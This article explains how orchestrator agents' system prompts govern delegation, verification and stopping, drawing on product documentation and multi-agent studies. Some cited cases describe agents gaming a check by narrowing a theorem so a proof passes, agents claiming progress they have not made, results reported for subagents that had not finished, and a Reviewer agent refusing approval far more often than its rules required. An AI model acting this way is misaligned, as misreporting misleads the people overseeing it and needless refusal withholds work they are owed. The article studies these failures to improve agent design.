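# System Prompts for Orchestrator Agents: How Instructions Shape Delegation, Verification and Stopping

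## What is an orchestrator agent, and what does its system prompt control?

An orchestrator agent is a language-model agent that plans a task, starts other agents (called subagents) to do parts of it, checks their results and decides when the work is complete. Developers use orchestrators for jobs that are too long or too broad for one agent to keep track of, such as reviewing a large body of code or researching a question across hundreds of web pages. An orchestrator's system prompt is a set of instructions that its developer places before the conversation and that applies to every step. Its wording affects whether the orchestrator starts two subagents or fifty, whether it opens the files that subagents cite, and whether it stops before the job is done.

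### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its input begins with the system prompt, followed by the user message, which holds the person's request. The model cannot open a file or search the web by itself, but it can write a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from the longer text. An agent is a model working in this loop until it completes its task or something stops it. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, lists an agent's components as a model, a prompt that defines its role, and a set of tools, and gives a pause for human review as an example of a stopping condition.

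The software around the model is called the harness. According to AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Dominik Kundel on OpenAI's coding agent, the harness assembles the context, exposes the tools, manages execution and carries state from one interaction to the next. It has to carry state because the model keeps no memory of the conversation between calls. The harness sends the conversation again with each call, including the system prompt, so the model receives the standing instructions at every step.

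The text that the model must read grows with the conversation, so a long task can exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent can fill the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Subagents are one way around the limit, since each has its own window, but whether splitting the work is worthwhile depends on the task.

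### The orchestrator's loop

Suppose a user asks for a security review of twelve source files. The orchestrator works out what the user wants and what they have ruled out. It then plans which files to group together and which to read first.

The orchestrator decides whether to do each part of the plan itself or delegate it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model bases this decision partly on a short description attached to each type of subagent, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The same documentation advises keeping quick, targeted changes in the main conversation and delegating self-contained work that produces a lot of output nobody will need again.

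The orchestrator writes a brief for each part it delegates, and the harness starts a subagent with that brief. Several subagents can run at once if their parts do not depend on one another. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes subagents working in parallel and returning their output to the primary agent, which combines it.

Even receiving the subagents' reports can go wrong. When a usage limit or server error cut a subagent short, earlier versions of Claude Code could return the error message as if it were the subagent's findings. The orchestrator also sometimes reported results for a background subagent that was still running. Anthropic has since fixed both faults.

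Then the orchestrator checks the reports against the request. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a project in which an orchestrator and five specialist agents turned a theorem from quantum physics into a proof that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. In one recurring pattern, a reviewer agent flags problems and a fixer agent patches them until the reviewer accepts the work or five rounds have passed. Even a strict check can pass work that doesn't meet the request. Early in the project, the agents added a condition that made the theorem easier to prove but much narrower. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct for the narrower theorem, and a human supervisor had to point out the mistake.

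If the check turns up a gap, the orchestrator revises its plan and goes round again. Otherwise it stops and writes its answer.

### Who sees what

Each agent in such a system has its own conversation. A Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic, this window contains the subagent's own system prompt, a few details of its environment, the brief, and in most cases the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not contain the user's conversation with the orchestrator, the files the orchestrator has already read, or the full system prompt of the main session. Two built-in subagents, one for searching code and one for planning, also start without the project's instruction files. A rule in those files, such as an order to ignore a certain directory, reaches these two subagents only if the brief includes it.

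The subagent returns only its final report to the orchestrator, while its searches and dead ends stay in its own context window. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, uses a similar design. Its director agent receives summaries instead of full records of tool calls, and passes the relevant findings from one subagent to another.

Limiting what passes between an orchestrator and its subagents has a benefit beyond saving space. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, argues that in code review, a fresh reviewer who sees the change without the builder's explanation has no earlier decision to defend. The drawback is that a subagent can't take into account a constraint its brief omits, and the orchestrator can't act on a doubt the subagent leaves out of its report. The orchestrator's prompt usually can't instruct the subagents directly, so it has to tell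 the orchestrator what to pass on and what to ask for in return.

Some systems let agents share more context. Claude Code offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, for side tasks that would otherwise need too much explaining. Lu and colleagues gave their agents a shared store of notes on what had worked and failed, so that later sessions would not explore the same dead ends again.

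### The parts of the prompt

Each decision in the loop needs an instruction, even if it is only one sentence. The sample below illustrates this for the twelve-file review, using "reviewers" to mean the three subagents.

| Part | Line of the prompt | Decision it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You coordinate a security review and answer for the final report. Three reviewers do the first reading. | Which work the orchestrator keeps for itself |
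| Planning | Before you start any reviewer, sort the twelve files into three groups of four. Keep files that call each other in the same group. | How to divide the task |
| Delegation rule | Start one reviewer per group, all at the same time. If a question concerns a single file, open it yourself. | Whether to delegate, and to how many |
| Brief format | Give each reviewer its four file paths, the user's request word for word, and this form for the report: file, verdict, line number, fault, reason. | What the subagent knows, and what comes back |
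| Verification | Open the cited line before you accept any fault. If a report leaves out a file, send that file back. | Whether to accept a report |
| Stop rule | Stop when all twelve files have a verdict, or after one repeat round. List any file without a verdict as unreviewed. | When to end, and how to describe unfinished work |
| Limits of authority | Do not edit any file, and tell the reviewers not to. If a fault looks urgent, tell the user and wait. | What needs a person's consent |

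Using three subagents has a precedent. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about that company's research agents, Willison (2025) quotes a published prompt instructing the lead agent to start several subagents in parallel, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. Even three may be too many for twelve short files, since a single agent could read them all.

The sample prompt also has no way to catch faults that a reviewer missed. The orchestrator opens every cited line, which will expose false alarms, but it never rechecks a file that a reviewer judged clean. A user more worried about missed faults than false alarms would want another verification instruction, perhaps one that has the orchestrator reread one clean file from each group.

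Limits of authority differ from the other parts because the harness can enforce many of them. In Claude Code, a developer can withhold the editing tools from a subagent or cap its number of turns. The harness also stops subagents from starting further subagents beyond five levels, and it does not accept a message from an agent as the user's approval for a pending permission request. If the reviewers in the sample had no way to edit files, the ban on editing would be redundant for them. The sentence about urgent faults would still be needed, because without it the orchestrator might improvise instead of turning to a person.

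Authority over the goal is harder to build into software. Lu and colleagues let their agents choose the proof techniques, but a human supervisor decided whether the formal statement matched the theorem intended in the physics literature. The supervisor reviewed the work six times and found between 10 and 30 issues each time.

### Two early designs

Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, November 2024) turned much of the loop into written forms. Its orchestrator has four helpers: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The orchestrator first fills in a task ledger, which lists the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. It then considers the team and writes a plan, which serves as a hint that no agent has to follow exactly.

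In each later round, the orchestrator fills in a second record, the progress ledger, by answering five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. If the answers show a loop or a lack of progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator interrupts the work, considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan, and all the agents clear their contexts. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum time or number of attempts. The orchestrator then gives an answer or its best guess.

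The model thus assesses each round, while a fixed threshold in the program determines how much stalling triggers a change of course. Magentic-One's helpers also see more than a Claude Code subagent does. According to *AgentX* (2025), which compares Magentic-One with other designs, every agent receives the list of facts and the plan. Each agent passes on its reflections on tool results but not the rest of its context.

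Fourney and colleagues tested the orchestrator by replacing it with a simpler one that only chose which agent should speak next. Performance fell by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. The simpler orchestrator lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to the other agents as well as the ledgers, so the drop can't be attributed to the ledgers alone. Removing only the file-reading agent caused a larger drop of 39%. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

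Later systems kept the ledger. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator still fills in a progress ledger each round, but a new plan needs the user's approval. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, reduces its ledger to an ID, a task, an owner and a status for each item. Automated checks confirm that every pending item has an owner, partly to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made.

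Anthropic's research system, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), relied more on the wording of its prompts. A lead agent thinks through the user's question and saves its plan to a separate memory so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates a context longer than 200,000 tokens. It starts subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. When it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. The design beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat.

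In early versions, agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers responded mainly by rewriting the prompts. They taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

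Anthropic also added rules for matching effort to the task, because it found that agents judge this poorly by themselves. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might get more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. Anthropic says the rules curbed excess effort on simple queries but reports no measurement of this, so their separate effect is unknown. The rules also addressed a weakness in the models of mid-2025. By August 2026, OpenAI said GPT‑5.6 was good at judging how many subagents a task needs, but it still recommended instructions about when to start them, so that the extra resources go only to tasks where they improve the result.

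## Does giving an agent a role change how it behaves?

The sample prompt for the twelve-file review opens by giving the orchestrator a role: "You coordinate a security review and answer for the final report." Developers use the word "role" for at least three kinds of instruction. A persona describes who the model should act as, such as an expert or a manager. A job description lists the agent's duties and the output it must produce. A grant of authority sets which tools and decisions belong to the agent. The same opening line could take any of these forms:

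| Kind of role | Rewritten line |
|---|---|
| Persona | You are an expert security manager with twenty years of experience. |
| Job description | You divide the twelve files among the reviewers, check their findings, and write a report with a verdict for every file. |
| Authority | You decide which findings enter the report. You may start reviewers and send files back to them, but you may not edit code. |

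The persona doesn't determine any of the decisions the orchestrator makes in its loop. The job description specifies what the orchestrator must produce, and the grant of authority specifies who settles disagreements about it. Whatever the prompt permits, the orchestrator can't start reviewers without a tool for doing so.

Real prompts mix the three. In ChatDev, an early system for writing software, the Chief Executive Officer agent's prompt combines the title with broad duties such as being "an active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues" (reproduced in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, 2025). A lead-agent prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also starts with a title, "Work as the lead of a team of engineers", but the rest of it covers the delegation tool, including how to run subagents in parallel and when to reuse an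 old subagent instead of starting a new one.

### Early role-playing teams

Early multi-agent systems relied on roles to keep chatbots on a task without a person steering them. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A person supplied an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. The trader gave one instruction at a time, and the programmer answered each with a solution and asked for the next. The trader therefore did part of an orchestrator's job by planning the steps and deciding when the task was finished. At that point, its prompt required it to reply with only a fixed end-of-task marker.

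The agents didn't always stay in their roles. Sometimes the programmer began giving instructions and the trader followed them. In other conversations the programmer repeated the instruction back, or promised to do something and then didn't. Some pairs got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. The prompts contained lines against these failures, including "Never flip roles!", but Li and colleagues also had the program end a conversation if the programmer gave an instruction, if the trader gave none for three rounds, or if the total reached 40 messages.

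Human judges preferred CAMEL's solutions to a single answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of comparisons, and preferred the single answer in 10.4%. This result can't be attributed to the roles alone, because CAMEL had many turns to work on each task, and GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed its conversations into the final solutions that the judges read.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a system for writing software, gives each agent a name, a goal, constraints and a document or piece of code to deliver. The Product Manager writes a requirements document, which the Architect turns into a system design. The Project Manager turns the design into a task list, the Engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance agent tests it. An agent starts work only when the documents it needs have arrived. Tools also differ by role, with web search for the Product Manager and code execution for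 the Engineer.

Hong and colleagues tested the roles by adding them one or two at a time. An Engineer working alone scored 1.0 out of 4 for whether its software ran, and its code needed 10 human corrections. With a Product Manager, an Architect and a Project Manager added, the score rose to 4.0 and the corrections fell to 2.5. But every added role also brought another agent and another document, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the roles' wording. The Project Manager also does little managing. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes the original code as using a fixed order of work and giving the task list to a single Engineer.

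*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the wording. The system splits a software project into subtasks and assigns two agents to each, one to give instructions and one to follow them. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. A subtask ends when two modifications leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation.

When Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from all the agents' system prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Overall quality, a combined score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop from removing any component. However, the deleted roles contained task instructions as well as job titles. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. A reviewer whose role asked for careful bug detection found more faults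 than a reviewer without that role, who tended to give vague feedback. These instructions might have worked just as well without the job titles.

### Expert personas and accuracy

Researchers have tested personas more carefully on questions with known answers. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions, using nine open models from four families. The personas included lawyers, software engineers, mothers and friends, and the control prompt contained only the question. No persona produced a statistically significant improvement over the control across the models, and some made particular models worse. Personas that matched the question's subject improved accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points compared with mismatched ones (a regression coefficient of 0.004).

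Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best persona for each question in hindsight raised accuracy considerably. They then tried to predict the best persona in advance, but most of their methods did little better than picking one at random. Much of the gain from hindsight is probably luck, since a model that attempts a multiple-choice question 162 times has many chances to pick the right answer.

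Personas can still change what a model writes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and compared them with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases for every model and dataset, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the differences.

In later work, expert personas did somewhat better on accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks when the persona named a fairly specific field. With very narrow experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many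 as it improved on.

Irrelevant details were a bigger problem. Giving the model a name or a favorite color could lower its performance by almost 30 percentage points. That figure reflects the worst result in a group of irrelevant personas, not the effect of a typical name. Even so, there is little reason to give an orchestrator a name or backstory that its work doesn't need.

In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion to Zheng's on harder academic questions. Expert personas such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often reduced it. According to a summary page, *Basil et al 2025*, the study tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still encourages users to assign roles,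 according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the study, told the publication that personas matter less now than people expected when language models first came out.

Expert roles may improve qualities of an answer other than its accuracy. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers out of five. The average was 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with the best method of choosing one. The chosen roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.638 to 3.923 but lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.550. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. An orchestrator with an expert persona might therefore write briefs that are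 more technical but harder to follow, though the study did not test briefs.

### From answering questions to running a team

Most of these studies score one answer to one question. An orchestrator's persona could leave its factual accuracy unchanged and still affect how many subagents it starts or how soon it accepts their work. Some evidence suggests that personas matter more over longer tasks. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that demographic personas irrelevant to the work lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on agent tasks by up to 19%. Scores typically changed by only 2% to 5% on operating-system and database tasks, but by much more on tasks that needed multi-step planning and reasoning. However, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that in interactive tasks, the story a prompt builds around the task could override its persona instructions.

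*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of roles in a team. A Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all running on the same model, go through at most six cycles per problem. If the Reviewer approves an answer, the program submits it to an evaluator that has the correct solution and either passes the answer or returns a hint. Yang and colleagues tested the team on competition mathematics with three open models and on college science problems with two.

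They then replaced all three role prompts with the same text: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." In the new prompt, they also asked every agent for its current best answer. The order of work, the number of calls and the evaluator stayed the same, and the third agent still decided when to submit.

Without roles, the division of labor mostly disappeared. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first cycles, compared with at most 12% when they had roles. Most of the change came from the Planner, whose original prompt told it not to compute or state an answer. Yet the team's first submitted answers on mathematics were about as accurate as with roles for two of the models, and five percentage points more accurate for the third, gpt-oss-120b.

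The larger difference appeared after a wrong first answer. With Google's gemma-4 model on the mathematics problems, the team without roles eventually corrected 61% of its failures, compared with 22% for the team with roles. The main reason was that the Reviewer held back so many answers. Its team made only 1.27 submissions per failed problem, compared with 3.20 for the other team, and so received fewer hints. The Reviewer's prompt forbade approval right after a failure, but that rule applied to only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles, when it could approve, it refused 75% of the time. The third agent in the team without roles refused 4% of the time.

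Both teams gave the third agent the same authority, so the difference came from how the agent used it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to critique will look for flaws. To test the effect of the refusals, they kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, regardless of the Reviewer's decision. This raised gemma-4's recovery rate from 20% to 61% on a set of 400 problems.

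A strict Reviewer looks bad here partly because the evaluator is reliable and free to use. An orchestrator reviewing code often has no such evaluator, and accepting a bad report could do more harm than another round of checking. The main comparison was also exploratory, and the two teams saw the evaluator's hints in different formats. At equal numbers of verdicts, the teams' recovery rates differed by only about one percentage point, though correcting for a scoring fault gives the team with roles a small but significant lead of 2.9 points.

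Yang and colleagues also tried enforcing the Planner's job in software by giving it an output form with no field for an answer. The Planner then never gave a final answer, though it sometimes still did the Executor's calculations. Between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, because the agents used up their retries on output that broke the required format. With those runs counted as failures, enforcement made gemma-4 slightly less accurate and had no significant effect on the accuracy of the other two models.

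This experiment changed the whole team's instructions, and no agent in the team chose whom to delegate to. No published experiment appears to vary only the manager's role text while keeping its tools, subagents and budget fixed. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compares a prompt beginning "You are the leader of this team" with one for a behind-the-scenes coordinator. But the hidden coordinator can also edit other agents' messages, and the workers don't know it exists, so any difference could come from those changes instead of the wording.

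*Agents that Matter* (2026) separates the effect of having an orchestrator from the effect of which model fills that position. Removing the orchestrator lowered task success by 0.16 to 0.34 in systems with central coordination. Replacing its model generally made little difference, between −0.04 and +0.03. Automatically rewriting agents' prompts improved success in 61% of the cases tested, but these rewrites can change far more than an agent's role.

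Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, wrote the leader's behavior as program rules instead of a role prompt. The rules were based on three leadership styles from management theory and set when agents should explore, revise or accept an answer. Only two of 36 results improved on a simple majority vote of the agents' first answers, and both came from one model on one kind of task. Kwak used explicit rules because a model has to interpret a prompt, so deleting a sentence doesn't cleanly remove one behavior. A test of a manager's role text would have the same problem. It would need to record how many subagents the manager starts, which reports it checks and when it stops, because a final score might not show changes in these behaviors.

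## How do instructions change when an orchestrator delegates?

Some products let an orchestrator start subagents whenever they seem likely to help, while others require the user to ask first. Every subagent adds a handoff and the cost of another model run, so a delegation rule that suits a large investigation can slow down a small edit.

### Delegation rules in products

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, in mid-2026 the company's coding agent Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, because they use more tokens than a comparable run by one agent. In OpenAI's example, the user asks Codex to review six aspects of a code change, such as security and race conditions, using one agent for each, and then to summarize each result.

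Codex version 0.142, released on 22 June 2026, reportedly made this policy one of three modes. Vaughan writes in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that "disabled" rules out subagents, "explicit-request-only" keeps the old behavior, and "proactive" lets Codex start subagents whenever delegation seems useful. Standing instructions in a repository's AGENTS.md file don't count as a request in explicit-request-only mode, but they serve as hints in proactive mode. Vaughan adds that OpenAI has not documented in detail how Codex judges when delegation is useful.

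Claude Code has the opposite default. Claude delegates without being asked, and Anthropic suggests adding "use proactively" to a subagent's description to encourage this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model delegates more readily than earlier ones, which raises cost and time on small tasks. The guide includes a paragraph that developers can paste into their prompts. It tells the model to delegate only large, independent tasks, to do anything that needs only "a handful of tool calls" itself, and to prefer one subagent to several.

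Claude Code adds a delegation instruction for Opus 5 only when the developer uses the product's standard system prompt. Developers who write their own prompt have to supply the instruction themselves, so the same model can delegate sparingly in one application and freely in another.

*Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?* (Mercer, 2026) describes a bug report of 24 July 2026 in which a user said that Claude Code 2.1.219 had a built-in instruction telling Opus 5 not to start a subagent unless the user requested one. Mercer treats this as a reported diagnosis, not a statement from Anthropic. Tech Dev Notes, a third-party site, lists similar rules in its notes on a Claude Code update, including that Claude should not treat the word "thorough", or a task with several parts, as a reason to start several agents.

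If the bug report is right, a project could contain both a subagent marked "use proactively" and a built-in rule against using it unasked. Mercer's remedy is to phrase a standing policy as a request from the user, beginning "I am requesting the Agent tool for these cases", but he doesn't report testing how often this works. Users can also tell Claude to run a subagent for a task by mentioning its name with an @ sign.

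GitHub tested a more selective rule on users of Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. Its engineers had found that the main agent was starting subagents for narrow tasks and then waiting while they repeated its searches. Under the new policy, the main agent finds, reads, changes and checks a file itself, and delegates only broad exploration or work that can run in parallel. In an A/B test, the policy reduced tool failures per session by 23% and waiting time by 5% at the 95th percentile and 3% at the 75th, with no drop in quality.

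The 23% drop is in the number of failures, not the failure rate, so some of it may reflect fewer tool calls. The policy also changed what the main agent tells its subagents, so the delegation rule may account for only part of the improvement.

### When delegation saves time

Subagents working in parallel finish sooner than one agent working alone only if:

**briefing time + slowest subtask + merging time < sum of the subtasks**

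The left side is the time the orchestrator needs to write the briefs, wait for the last subagent and combine the reports. The right side is the time one agent would take to do the subtasks one after another. A subagent may also need time to learn what the orchestrator already knows, so Anthropic recommends using the main conversation when speed matters.

Suppose the three groups of files in the twelve-file review take 4, 5 and 6 minutes, writing the briefs takes 1 minute and merging takes 2. Delegation then takes 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 minutes, compared with 15 for a single agent.

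Suppose the user wants three small edits to code that the orchestrator has just read. The orchestrator could make them in 3 minutes, at 1 minute each. Three subagents working in parallel would take 2 minutes, because each has to read the code first. Writing the briefs and merging the edits would add 1 minute each, so delegation would take 4 minutes in total.

The time saved also depends on how the orchestrator divides and schedules the work. If one group of files took 12 of the 15 minutes, delegation would take 1 + 12 + 2 = 15 minutes and save no time. If the orchestrator waited for each subagent to finish before starting the next, it would lose time even with equal groups. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to say explicitly that tasks can run in parallel.

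Tokens have to be counted separately, because a single agent rereads the first group of files at every call while it works on the third. Suppose every agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each call adds 2,000. Each group of files takes ten calls, and the orchestrator needs six more to brief the reviewers and check their findings. Each edit takes two calls, plus one for a subagent to read the code, and the orchestrator needs two calls.

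| | Reviewing twelve files | Making three small edits |
|---|---|---|
| Time, one agent | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time, delegated | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Input tokens, one agent | 1,170,000 | 102,000 |
| Input tokens, delegated | 660,000 | 134,000 |

In this example, delegation uses 44% fewer input tokens for the review and 31% more for the edits. Real savings are probably smaller. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model label which earlier steps each call in a set of benchmark runs depended on, then recalculated the runs as if each subtask had its own context. The recalculated runs used 8% fewer input tokens and cost 2% less for the shortest tasks, and used 33% fewer and cost 30% less for the longest.

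The recalculated runs contained no briefs, reports or repeated reading, all of which use tokens. Subagents may also do work that a single agent would never have started, as happened in early versions of Anthropic's research system.

### What delegation does to accuracy

The inequality assumes that a subagent's answer is as good as the orchestrator's. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Lost in Delegation*, using questions that are easy to divide because each asks for a few independent facts: the publication years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, GDP growth in four countries, or the launch years of four products. Half of the datasets' conditions used facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff (the date their training data ends), and the other half used later facts, which the models could find only by searching the web.

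The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each worked in four setups. In the two with delegation, the orchestrator had no search tool. It sent parts of the question to subagents, which ran on the same model, searched the web and returned only their final answers.

| Setup | Instruction or method | Accuracy before cutoff | Accuracy after cutoff |
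|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Answer from memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | Search the web directly when unsure | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | Answer the parts you know and delegate the rest | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | Delegate every part | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, delegation had little effect on accuracy for older facts but lowered it by 9 to 11 percentage points for newer ones. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Qwen, the weakest single agent on books and GDP, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions.

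Letting the orchestrator choose whether to delegate did not solve the problem. Orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, and some of those answers were wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 as the year *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out. When the prompt forced it to delegate, it found the correct year, 2018.

Orchestrators caused some of the errors by changing the question. For example, a user asked when the 2026 book *The Night We Met* by Abby Jimenez came out. GPT-5 asked its subagent what year Lord Huron's song of the same title was released. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the book.

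Adding details often helps when the model knows the subject. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified what type of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for newer ones. As a single agent, it also guessed at newer books and was right 63% of the time. Stojanovska and colleagues argue that wrong guesses do less harm with a single agent, because the agent that guessed also sees the search results that contradict the guess.

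A similar problem arose when websites refused to let an agent open a page, as they sometimes did. A single agent received the refusal directly and could try another site, but an orchestrator received it only if the subagent passed it on. On items with a refused page, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% for forced delegation and 52% for optional delegation. Refusals did not always occur on the same items in each setup, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

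Orchestrators also repeated finished work. They rarely disputed a correct answer, but they sent the same task out again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. GPT-5 did this most often, with up to 54% of tasks on older GDP figures.

Stojanovska and colleagues then tried to fix two of the faults with extra instructions. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches lowered Qwen's share of repeats only slightly, from 19.4% to 17.7%, and GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. Telling subagents to report pages they could not open raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 0.73 to 0.64. This test had only 30 questions, so changes of that size could be chance.

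The experiment did not include an instruction to stop adding assumptions, because some assumptions are useful. For instance, naming the author of a novel called *Sebring* helped a subagent find the right book. An orchestrator could instead pass on the user's exact words and mark its own additions as guesses, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

Two features of the setup may have put the subagents at a disadvantage. The subagents had instructions to use search tools "judiciously", while the single agent had instructions to search if it didn't know the answer. Each subagent could also make at most two searches and open at most three pages per call. A single agent with four countries to look up had eight searches and twelve pages, and could use most of them on the hardest country.

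The questions were also short enough for one agent to handle, so separate context windows offered little benefit. Anthropic's research system, which did much better than a single agent on the company's own evaluation, worked on broader questions. Stojanovska and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which found that the benefits of coordination depend on the task's structure and the model's capability, and that the overhead can outweigh those benefits.

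### Guidance based on past runs

Most delegation rules describe a type of task and rely on the model to recognize it. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) bases its rules on measurements. The researchers had an expensive lead model and a cheap worker model each complete the same tasks alone. Another model then divided the records of these runs into recurring subtasks, such as backend logic or page styling, and a judge model scored the quality of both models' work on each subtask.

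The lead's prompt labels each subtask "delegate", "keep" or "conditional", which leaves the decision to the lead. The labels come from a formula:

**score = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk**

Saving is the share of the lead's cost avoided by using the worker. Risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, is halfway between the average and the worst drop in quality when the worker replaces the lead. The developer chooses δ, and a higher value favors saving money. A score of at least 0.15 means "delegate", and −0.15 or below means "keep". Planning and wrapping up always stay with the lead.

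Arya and Jain tested the method on ViBench, where agents build web applications from written requirements, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. On ViBench, the lead was GLM 5.2 and the worker was MiniMax M3. On Terminal-Bench, they were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, respectively.

| Setup | ViBench score (cost) | Terminal-Bench pass rate (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 ($0.83) | 54.3% ($1.17) |
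| Lead alone, with the list of subtasks as a plan | 68.9 ($0.50) | 58.7% ($0.99) |
| Delegation without guidance | 75.6 ($0.59) | 54.3% ($1.07) |
| Delegation with guidance, δ = 0.10 | 65.4 ($0.60) | 54.3% ($0.98) |
| Delegation with guidance, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 ($0.67) | 60.9% ($1.19) |

Guidance with δ at 0.75 scored best on both benchmarks, but only slightly better than unguided delegation. On Terminal-Bench, with 23 test tasks run twice each, the difference was three more successes in 46 runs. On ViBench, the lead agent delegated about as often with δ at 0.10 as with no guidance (10 and 12 times in 30 builds), but it scored ten points lower with δ at 0.10. Either the labels led it to delegate the wrong work, or the scores vary a great deal between runs.

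The quality measurements also had almost no influence on the best ViBench result. The worker was at least 61% cheaper on every subtask, so with δ at 0.75 the saving added at least 0.46 to the score, while risk could subtract at most 0.25. Every subtask therefore got the label "delegate" except planning, wrapping up and one on which the judge had low confidence. Without measuring quality, a developer could have written nearly the same rule by telling the orchestrator to keep the planning and give the cheap model most of the building work.

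Delegation may have worked better here than in *Lost in Delegation* because the lead and the worker shared a workspace. The lead could open the files the worker had changed instead of relying on the worker's report. Each brief also had to state the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the acceptance criteria.

### Written rules and enforced limits

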